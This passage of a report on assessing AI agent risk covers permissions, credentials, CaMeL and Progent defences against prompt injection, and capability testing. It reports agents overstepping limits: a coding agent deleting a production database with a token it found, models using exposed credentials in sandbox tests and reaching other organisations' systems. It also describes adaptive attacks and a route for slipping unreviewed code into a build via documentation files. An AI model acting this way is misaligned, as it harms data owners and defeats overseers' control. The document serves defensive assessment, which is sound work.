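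An assessor reviewing the tool in September could reasonably have put its blast radius at two colleagues' computers, counting only what the tool could reach directly, or at several billion dollars, following that access onwards to the signing service. The larger estimate was closer to what happened, but most of the damage came from what lay beyond the tool. Anyone able to run a script against the signing service could apparently complete enormous withdrawals without another person's approval.

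Assigning the AI tool a percentage of the loss would be a mistake. If the attackers needed both the tool and the broad permission, removing either would have stopped them, and the full $6.3 billion could be attributed to each. But they might have reached the two developers without the tool, since they had already spent months inside Binance and had compromised two engineers by other means. In that case, removing the tool would only have delayed them, while a narrower permission might still have prevented the theft.

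The total harm also depended on what happened after the theft. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, and *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that it rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Customers still lost some of their usual access for weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026), Binance suspended withdrawals as a precaution after the theft and did not say it had restored them until 26 November, when a few networks were still affected.

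## Narrowing permissions and checking the result

A narrower permission might have prevented the Binance theft, but it isn't always obvious which permission to narrow. In an example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads input in a set format. The code is in a private repository, the shared store for a project's files. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for teammates to review. It may not merge the change into the main code or put it into production.

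Requiring a person to accept each fix limits the damage from a bad one, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking the code. To prevent that, the company also has to limit what data the agent can access, where it can send data, which credentials it has, and how much the text it reads can influence what it does.

### Removing data and write access

The simplest step is to remove a data source. The agent doesn't need the customer database or the team's email to fix a parser, so the company can disconnect both. Then the agent can't leak or damage them, whether through a planted instruction or by mistake. But it also loses some context. If the bug appears only with one customer's file, a developer may have to prepare a sample with personal details removed. The agent also still has access to the repository, including any passwords programmers have saved in it.

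Making access read-only prevents changes and deletions. The coding agent has to write its proposed fix somewhere, but its access to the main code and to production can be read-only. A person must then merge every fix, even trivial ones. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, and a reviewer can still merge a harmful proposal.

OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. It would therefore have the repository's own rules block unsafe changes, such as disabling a security test. Those rules apply whichever tool the agent uses, unlike a rule built into one of its tools.

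### Limiting destinations and credentials

The company could let the coding agent contact only the repository and an approved library of software packages. A hijacked agent then couldn't send the code to a stranger's server, but the agent also couldn't look up the documentation for an unfamiliar package. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar warns that strict lists of allowed destinations make an agent less useful and have to be updated for every new service. McKerchar works at Sophos, which sells security products, but is open about the drawbacks of each control.

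Data can also leak through a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company allows outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can send sensitive data in a plausible email. The coding agent could also copy a password into its pull request description. That does little harm if only the team can read the description, but a great deal if the repository is public.

Credentials can be limited by time and by task. OpenAI recommends creating a token when a task starts, tied to the agent and to the person who requested the task. The agent's harness then exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one kind of action. For the parser bug, credentials might allow the agent to read one repository and open a pull request there for an hour. Anyone who stole them the next day could not use them. The company needs a system to issue such credentials, and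 a long job may fail when one expires. A hijacked agent can still misuse a credential before it expires.

McKerchar suggests keeping credentials away from the agent entirely. A separate program holds the key, makes the request and returns only the answer. But if the agent can choose the address, it may be able to make the program send the key to an attacker. The program should therefore also fix the address and the form of the request. The agent can then use only services that someone has set up for it.

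### The deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental software company. Railway, the company's hosting provider, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found an old, long-lived token on the user's machine that carried broad permissions, and used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API.

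Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can be restricted to a single environment such as testing. Outside apps can also get specific permissions through OAuth. The token in this case covered the whole account, and the loss was possible because it could delete any storage there immediately. Railway's website delayed storage deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface didn't.

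When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, its founder, Jer Crane, replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. An agent that can read a token has whatever access the token gives, so an assessor has to count that access even though PocketOS may not have intended to grant it.

Abdelwahab says the right kind of token existed but Railway didn't make the choice clear, which seems only partly right. A token restricted to a test environment would have protected production. But workspace and project tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a program can act, not what it can do there. PocketOS needed the token only for web domains, but a token limited to its production project might still have been able to delete that project's database. Preventing that would take permissions for specific actions, such as allowing a token to change domains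 but not delete anything.

Railway later restored the data. It says the backups only looked unavailable and that it also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to backups, and is reassessing its token permissions, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay is easy to add and useful because it works even if every other limit fails, although it can't undo a leak.

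Railway has an interest in presenting this as a problem with AI agents in general, but its account includes admissions about its own product and agrees with Crane's on the main facts. There was no attacker, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar later loss caused by an agent with access to a production server. Without access to a production credential, OpenAI's coding agent could only propose such a deletion in a draft.

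### Separating untrusted text from decisions

The coding agent has to read text that strangers may have written, and it has access to private code. Under Meta's Rule of Two, it could not change anything important without supervision. A less restrictive approach is to let the agent handle untrusted text but prevent that text from determining its actions.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does this with two models and an ordinary program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

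1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted content. It writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. Ordinary software runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, a "quarantined" model with no tools extracts it.
4. The software labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's rules.

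Suppose the developer asks the agent to send the finished fix to whoever reported the bug. Instructions planted in the bug report can't add a new action, because the plan already exists. They could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but the company can forbid sending private code to an address that came from untrusted text.

The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan before it knows what the files contain. That is awkward for debugging, where a programmer reads an error message before deciding where to look next. The plan can include alternatives, but only ones the model thought of in advance, and untrusted text can still influence which one the software follows.

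*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a lighter approach. The agent reads everything and decides as it goes, but software checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, and blocks any call the list doesn't allow. A language model drafts the list from the user's request. For the parser bug, the list might allow the agent to read files in one repository, run the approved tests and open a draft pull request, but not merge it.

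The same language model proposes changes to the list as the agent learns more. A logic-checking program compares each new version with the old one, and Progent applies the new version automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old one didn't. Any expansion needs approval. Planted text may lead the model to propose a new permission, but that permission can't be added without approval. The text can still cause the agent to misuse tools already on the list or tell the user something false.

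### How well the limits work in tests

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, which has ten other scenarios.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts AgentDojo for teams of agents in which one agent assigns work to specialists. It calls this version MultiAgentDojo and reports results for five models, each tested on 949 attack cases. In the table, attack success is the share of test cases in which the planted instruction worked.

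| System and test | Model | Attack success without limits | Attack success with limits | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL on each agent, MultiAgentDojo | Average of five | 12.9% | 0.2% | Substantially fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, MultiAgentDojo | Average of five | 12.9% | 0.0% | Slightly fewer again |

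The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 cases. In each success, one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions, and the second agent trusted it. Connecting agents that were each secure alone made them vulnerable, so a company that adds a second agent can't assume that the first one's protection still holds. Multi-CaMeL fixes this vulnerability by sending instructions and untrusted data separately.

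*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the original CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance with teams of agents. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agents couldn't change their plans after seeing the data.

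For a company using a strong model, this looks like a poor trade-off. The 12.9% average comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without any limits, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had very little to prevent. But these attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts may succeed against GPT-5.5. The retrained version of Shade supports this warning, since it broke every coding scenario against Opus 5. CaMeL's protection should hold up better against adaptive attackers because it doesn't rely on a model recognising an attack.

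Similar caution applies to Progent's 1.0%. *ROPE* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that adaptive attacks on agents protected by Progent succeeded about 3.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.4% with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Both rates are well above 1.0%, but the Qwen rate is still far below the roughly 69% reported when the only defence was to mark untrusted text.

Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate with Progent set to accept every proposed expansion, as a careless user might. The guarantee against new permissions doesn't apply in that mode. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could cause Progent's updates to loosen its limits, which is a fair criticism of this mode. It also says people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. When a person reviewed the first policy and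 every expansion, the attack success rate fell to 0%.

The quality of the rules matters for later systems too. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents CoDA, which also had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, even against adaptive attacks. This shows that CoDA can enforce good rules, but the researchers gave it an ideal policy for each task, so they didn't test whether a busy company would write such rules.

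CaMeLoT, the system Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. This lets it enforce a rule such as "close every ticket you open", which CaMeL can't easily do because it checks one call at a time. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT points the model to the violation so that the model can try again. For the coding agent, a company could require every plan to run the security tests before opening a pull request. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to analyse them, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

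Simpler defences can reduce usefulness even more. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attacker still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A company that looked only at the fixed-attack result would miss both the large loss of usefulness and the weak protection against a determined attacker.

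*AutoDojo* also suggests that users can limit an agent without new software by fully specifying its task. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent to work out what to do, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the task. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent told to "fix this parser bug" has less reason to follow a stray instruction than one told to "deal with the open issues".

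McKerchar says that none of the main agent products, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted designs like CaMeL by spring 2026. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to two popular toolkits for building agents and to the coding product OpenHands, and around 1% of attacks succeeded. That shows Progent can work with real products, but not that their makers have adopted it. Most products include some kind of sandbox, though McKerchar says users often have to switch it on. A buyer should ask which limits are available and which are on by default.

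### Approval fatigue

The coding agent's last safeguard is the teammate who reviews its pull request. A person can notice that a change is allowed but foolish, which a fixed rule can't do. But review takes time and requires someone to be available. McKerchar estimates seconds to minutes for approving a single action and hours for a pull request.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention. If the agent opens 40 pull requests a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, one reviewer needs more than three hours a day. After a few weeks of harmless changes, that reviewer will probably start to skim. McKerchar calls this approval fatigue and says people approve requests without checking them when asked too often, but gives no figure for how quickly this happens. Progent's 0% with a human reviewer is therefore a best case, because someone taking part in a security experiment is presumably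 more alert than a developer doing routine reviews.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. McKerchar would approve safe, frequent actions automatically and save people's attention for rare, irreversible ones. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If 100 tasks produced 500 updates, a person would see about 30 requests, but would still have to know which of them were dangerous.

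OpenAI recommends that a request state the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination. A reviewer who could easily approve "Allow access to the repository?" without thinking has a reason to stop at "Merge 14 changed lines, one of which disables a security test".

OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult, such as too many approvals, may also push users towards less governed alternatives. A developer who has to wait a day for permission might paste private code into a personal chatbot, where none of the company's limits apply. OpenAI advises telling people which limit blocked them and what evidence would justify an exception.

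### Utah's prescribing pilot

A company can start with strict approval and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
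- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This list stays in place as the review loosens, so even an unreviewed mistake can't produce a prescription for a dangerous pill.

Suppose one decision in 200 is seriously wrong, each patient gets one decision, and physicians recognise every error. The chance of seeing at least one error is about 39% after 100 patients and 92% after 500. A clean first stage would therefore be weak evidence that the system is safe, and detecting errors would depend heavily on the second stage. But review after the fact can only correct a prescription the patient may already have used, which is tolerable for a mild skin cream but not for insulin. If physicians then checked 20 decisions a week, they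 would find an error of this kind in only about one week in ten.

The legal permission is narrow too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to offer only the services in its agreed proposal, for twelve months from launch. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm from the system's output, so it has a financial reason to keep checking that output after the compulsory reviews become less frequent.

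A team could widen the coding agent's access in the same way. It might review every pull request at first, then let the agent merge documentation corrections by itself while someone checks them each week. Completing a set number of reviews isn't enough to justify wider access, since 100 reviews that found ten serious mistakes would be a reason to tighten the limits. The team should decide in advance what error rate would justify moving to the next stage and what result would justify returning to the previous one.

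### Permissions that grow, and when to assess again

Companies often do the opposite of Utah, starting with broad access and planning to restrict it later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

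These figures are managers' descriptions of their own companies and don't measure what agents can do. The 70% also doesn't distinguish a company that lets AI close duplicate support tickets from one that lets it change production systems. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative because the same people gave both answers. It suggests that an assessor should ask for a particular agent's records rather than accept a general assurance.

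Raghu Nandakumara, of the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if companies worry about this, but the explanation is plausible, because nobody complains about an unused permission and removing one that turns out to be needed breaks somebody's work.

Expiry dates help because they make access end by default. If permissions lapse after three months unless someone renews them, the ones nobody uses will disappear. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. McKerchar suggests that when an agent needs a new tool, it should propose the change in a pull request for a person to merge. The coding agent could then propose new permissions for itself but not grant them, just as it can propose a fix but not merge it.

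Besides the changes on OpenAI's checklist (new tools, data, autonomy or environments), several events should trigger a new assessment:

- The agent can contact a new destination, serves new users or starts working with another agent.
- Someone changes the model, its settings or its safeguards.
- Someone removes an approval step or raises a limit.
- Something goes wrong, or a limit blocks an attempt that nobody expected.

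The assessor doesn't need to repeat everything each time, but should test both security and usefulness. For the coding agent, the assessor should plant a harmless instruction in a test repository and confirm that the repository refuses the forbidden change, even if the agent attempts it. OpenAI advises keeping enough evidence to show what the agent attempted and what happened. The assessor should also give the agent some ordinary bugs to see whether the limits stop it from fixing them.

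If the team lets the coding agent merge documentation, the assessor should check what counts as documentation. In some projects, the build system runs code examples from those files, so the agent could put code into the build without review.

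## Deciding when model capability must also be assessed

The model partly determines whether the coding agent uses a documentation file to get unreviewed code into the build. A weak model would probably never notice the route, while a strong one might work it out from an error message and use it to finish a job. An assessor who treats the model as a part that fails at some measured rate will miss this difference. There are four arguments for examining the model itself more closely, and each has a reasonable reply.

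### Harm through text alone

A plain chat window has about the smallest integration footprint a product can have, but that doesn't show whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. The model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic said it held this judgement with some uncertainty.

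Narayanan and Kapoor think the laboratory work is the real obstacle. They reply in *AI safety is not a model property* that testers should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. That seems the right quantity to measure. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to estimate it, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and testers compare how often they succeed.

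*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card that give some idea of how much the newer Mythos 5.2 helps. In an exercise involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model, though they were guessing, since they hadn't tried. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. It apparently saved people a great deal of reading and computing but helped much less with deciding what was worth trying.

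A defender of the footprint can point out that the deployment still determines who gets this help, since a product's filters and users are part of its deployment. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic blocks most biology research tasks in Fable, which anyone can use, and requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos.

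A company buying an office assistant doesn't need to test whether the model can help someone build weapons, and couldn't do it well. It should find out which version of the model it is getting, whether the developer's filters come with it, and who will be able to type into it. A company that puts a downloadable model on a public website doesn't have the developer's filters, so it needs the capability results before it launches, even if the model is connected to very little.

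### One flaw in many products

Suppose 1,000 companies use assistants built on one model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If every failure comes from a single flaw in the shared model, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 companies have a failure at once. In both cases the average is ten failures a year, and each company's assessor would correctly put its own risk at 1%.

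The difference matters to whoever has to deal with all the failures at once. A bank can probably stop one fraudulent payment after a phone call, but not a thousand in an afternoon. Sienicki and Sienicki mention shared models as one reason failures might become correlated, but add that this alone doesn't establish a catastrophe.

Real products fall between the two extremes. They have different prompts, filters and tools, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. But products from different developers aren't fully independent. In the public hacking competition, one family of attacks worked on nine models.

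Narrow permissions are the best response here. If each of the 1,000 assistants can leak only a few addresses, the bad year brings a thousand small leaks, which is unpleasant but manageable. A company can limit its own assistant's permissions without knowing about the flaw, but it can't limit those of the other 999, some of which will have very broad access. Only the developer can fix the flaw for all of them, and only a developer, an insurer or a regulator is likely to see how many products share it.

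Developers' changes also reach everyone at once. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's early tests of Fable 5.2 recorded about 60% fewer blocked cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which was the weak point in the September coding tests. Sending it fewer requests may well have made coding products safer, though their owners' inventories would show no change.

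### General tools and the model's skill

Model capability hardly matters in some products. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme example, a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Even a highly capable model in that system could only classify pictures. The furniture retailer's agent is closer to this extreme than to the opposite one, since it has four tools and each does one kind of thing.

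"Can run shell commands" takes up one line in an inventory, but it covers actions with no obvious limit, and what an agent manages to do with them depends on how capable it is. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives the milder example of GitHub's MCP server, which is one entry on a list of tools but lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Conversely, four different search tools all allow much the same action. The paper therefore recommends listing actions rather than tools. This helps with GitHub but less with a shell, because nobody can write out everything a skilled programmer could do with one.

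A model's skill also affects whether an estimate of blast radius can ignore steps that need an undiscovered flaw. Ignoring them is sensible if finding a flaw takes an expert several weeks, but less so if the agent can find one by itself. Pogorelec reports that in an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that openly available models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but I would not apply that judgement to the models of 2026.

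Anthropic's filters block Fable from writing exploits for the flaws it finds, so the shortcut is more reliable for a product built on Fable than for one built on an equally able model without filters. But Anthropic decided to let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

An assessor can avoid assessing capability by assuming that the agent will do anything its environment permits. This gives an upper limit on harm that doesn't depend on the model's skill, provided the agent can't escape the environment. The limit is low enough to be useful when the agent has a shell in a sealed container with a copy of one repository. If the shell is on an engineer's laptop, the harm could extend to nearly the entire company, and a limit that high does little to guide decisions. The choice is then between restricting the environment and finding out what the model can do. Restricting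 the environment is usually better, because the restrictions will still work after the next model comes out.

### Access nobody meant to give

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found, and some models seem much more likely than others to use what they find. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

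The rate differed nearly 13-fold between the two models, even though the test conditions were the same and a list of what each could reach would therefore have been identical.

Similar incidents have happened outside planned sandbox tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after the models were mistakenly connected to the internet during exercises they had been told were offline.

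A company that relies on its model's restraint instead of fixing its containment has made a poor choice, but people do misconfigure systems. The plan for those exercises, for example, presumably specified "no internet access". A company can judge how much harm such a mistake is likely to cause from how the model behaves when it comes across a gap in containment.

More capable models are not necessarily the ones to worry about. Mythos 5.2 is the newer and stronger of the two, but it used the outside access far less, so ranking the models by capability would have put them in the wrong order. Capability affects what a model could do with a stray password, while its tendencies affect whether it tries, and those tendencies need a separate test. Many arguments for "capability assessment" are really arguments for testing both capability and tendencies.

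A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work, which makes tests of tendencies less reliable in a way that doesn't affect a list of permissions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The 3.1% could therefore be too low for ordinary use. In September, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, and said the incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty.

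### What current rules measure

Lawmakers, regulators and companies have all had to decide what to count. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule or framework | What it mainly measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Computing used in training, with a longer list of criteria for individual cases | Duties apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
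| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | What the system is for | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Capabilities and tendencies, plus tools, oversight and users | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Data, systems, actions, reversibility and autonomy | Voluntary, launched January 2026 |
| Khoo and colleagues' framework | Actions an agent can take, its parts and its design | Published proposal, open to any organisation |
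| Anthropic's safety policy | Dangerous capabilities | The company's own policy, with some thresholds updated by August 2026 |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, is the only one of these that legally binds companies, and it sorts AI in two separate ways. For general-purpose models, the European Commission presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, and can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose one have extra duties, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents.

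A computing threshold is easy to apply, since a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts, but it may not pick out the right models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws of this kind assume more capable models will come from bigger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo also warned that developers would find capability elsewhere, and this has held up much better than the paper's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", since both OpenAI and Anthropic have since published curves showing continued improvement.

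*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes relevant figures. In it, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better.

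Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches it to write code and solve problems. A developer can change the measured loss by arranging the training or formatting the evaluation differently. And a limit based on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

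According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149). An assessor who knew only the loss would have wrongly judged GPT-4.5 to be more capable than o3.

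The EU measures training compute rather than loss, and its total includes reinforcement learning, so the Act avoids that problem. A compute threshold can still miss capable models, though. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that policymakers had settled on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily", and a threshold set there would have missed those models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should catch more. But if developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of compute, stronger models will gradually fall below any fixed threshold.

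The Act has a partial remedy in Annex XIII, which lists criteria the Commission can use to designate a model that falls below the threshold. Some describe the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results. Others relate more closely to its footprint, such as the tools it has access to, its number of registered users, and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. But the Commission would still assess the model across the whole market, and Annex XIII doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular company's assistant can both read contracts and email strangers.

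The Act's other classification, by use, depends on a system's purpose rather than what it is connected to. An assistant that summarises a company's mail is not normally high-risk. If the company has it filter job applications, it normally is, although the mailbox, tools and credentials may be the same. An agent that pays suppliers isn't on the high-risk list merely because it can move money. Classifying by purpose makes sense for a law concerned with people's rights and safety, but it makes the legal category a poor guide to blast radius.

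The EU code of practice combines the approaches more thoroughly. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, which covers only the most powerful models, developers are supposed to consider a model's capabilities and tendencies together with its tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. They are also supposed to test the model with the kind of tool access it will have in use. A developer can do that for typical products, but not for a customer's unusual in-house system that it doesn't know about.

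The framework for agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is the official document closest to the approach of listing connections. Under this framework, organisations that deploy agents should consider what sensitive data and outside systems an agent can reach, whether it can write as well as read, whether its actions can be undone, and how independently it works. A company could answer most of these questions from the inventory it already has.

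Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work at Singapore's government technology agency, published a framework that is separate from the official one but easily confused with it. They use "capability" to mean an action an agent can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments, rather than skill on a test. Most of what they call capability would therefore count as footprint in this report. Each entry in their risk register links a source, a way of failing and a result. In one example, an agent manages data badly and overwhelms a database with repeated queries.

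Their definitions can be usefully exact. "Official communication" means publishing on an organisation's behalf without human oversight, so the retailer's agent lacks that capability as long as a clerk approves every reply. The agent does have internet access, which the framework links to prompt injection from malicious websites. I am less convinced that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. An agent that can search, transcribe speech and draw pictures has more capabilities than one that can only send money, but it may be less risky. Khoo and colleagues add that the size of a capability's impact matters, and that should matter most.

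### Company thresholds

Company policies come closest to measuring the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about development and release. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are capability levels of this kind. These policies depend on the quality of their tests, and Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, argued in early 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play.

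Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees scores rise, and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, without having said beforehand what score would count. Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions and agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2, but disagrees with Anthropic over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, given that the evaluator METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company. By August, Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new weapons, according to its Risk Report. Updating a threshold can be a sensible response to better evidence, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company that set it can also change it.

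Narayanan and Kapoor also see an incentive problem. A developer has good reason to look for dangerous answers it can train away, but much less reason to look for a misuse that no change to the model would prevent, because if it found one, it would have to release the model knowing about it. They want outside testers to lead the search for such misuses, but warn that funding can bias outsiders too.

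### Matching the assessment to the decision

A capability assessment is most useful to people who make one decision for everybody. Developers need it to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which filters, and regulators need it to choose which developers to supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor add early warning as another use, which fits their general scepticism. If tests show that models can now automate a complicated attack, defenders can prepare for it whether or not a particular model refuses to help.

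Kaplan's post concerns an even larger decision, how fast to keep building stronger models. According to oaoage, the measures Anthropic wants to track for this decision include general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would learn almost nothing about that speedup by auditing mailbox assistants, however many it audited.

Customers can use the footprint to make decisions that the developer can't make for them, such as which folders to disconnect, which payments need a second person's approval and how long an access token should last. A capability score helps little with these decisions. For example, a high score in biology doesn't help an office manager decide whether the model should be able to read personnel files.

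Some decisions depend on both what a model is connected to and what it can do. The retailer probably needs only its list of four tools, the success rates for attacks on its chosen model, and a limit on which web pages the agent may fetch. For a coding agent with a shell, the company should also ask the developer how good this exact version is at finding software flaws, and how it behaved when a test left credentials exposed. If the developer doesn't publish an answer, the company can assume the worst and isolate the environment accordingly. The same questions are worth asking whenever a limit works only because the agent hasn't found a way around it.

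Most companies will first encounter the problem when their supplier replaces the model. The agent's tools, permissions and users stay the same, so a company that reviews agents only when their connections change won't review this one again, even if the new model is much easier to hijack.
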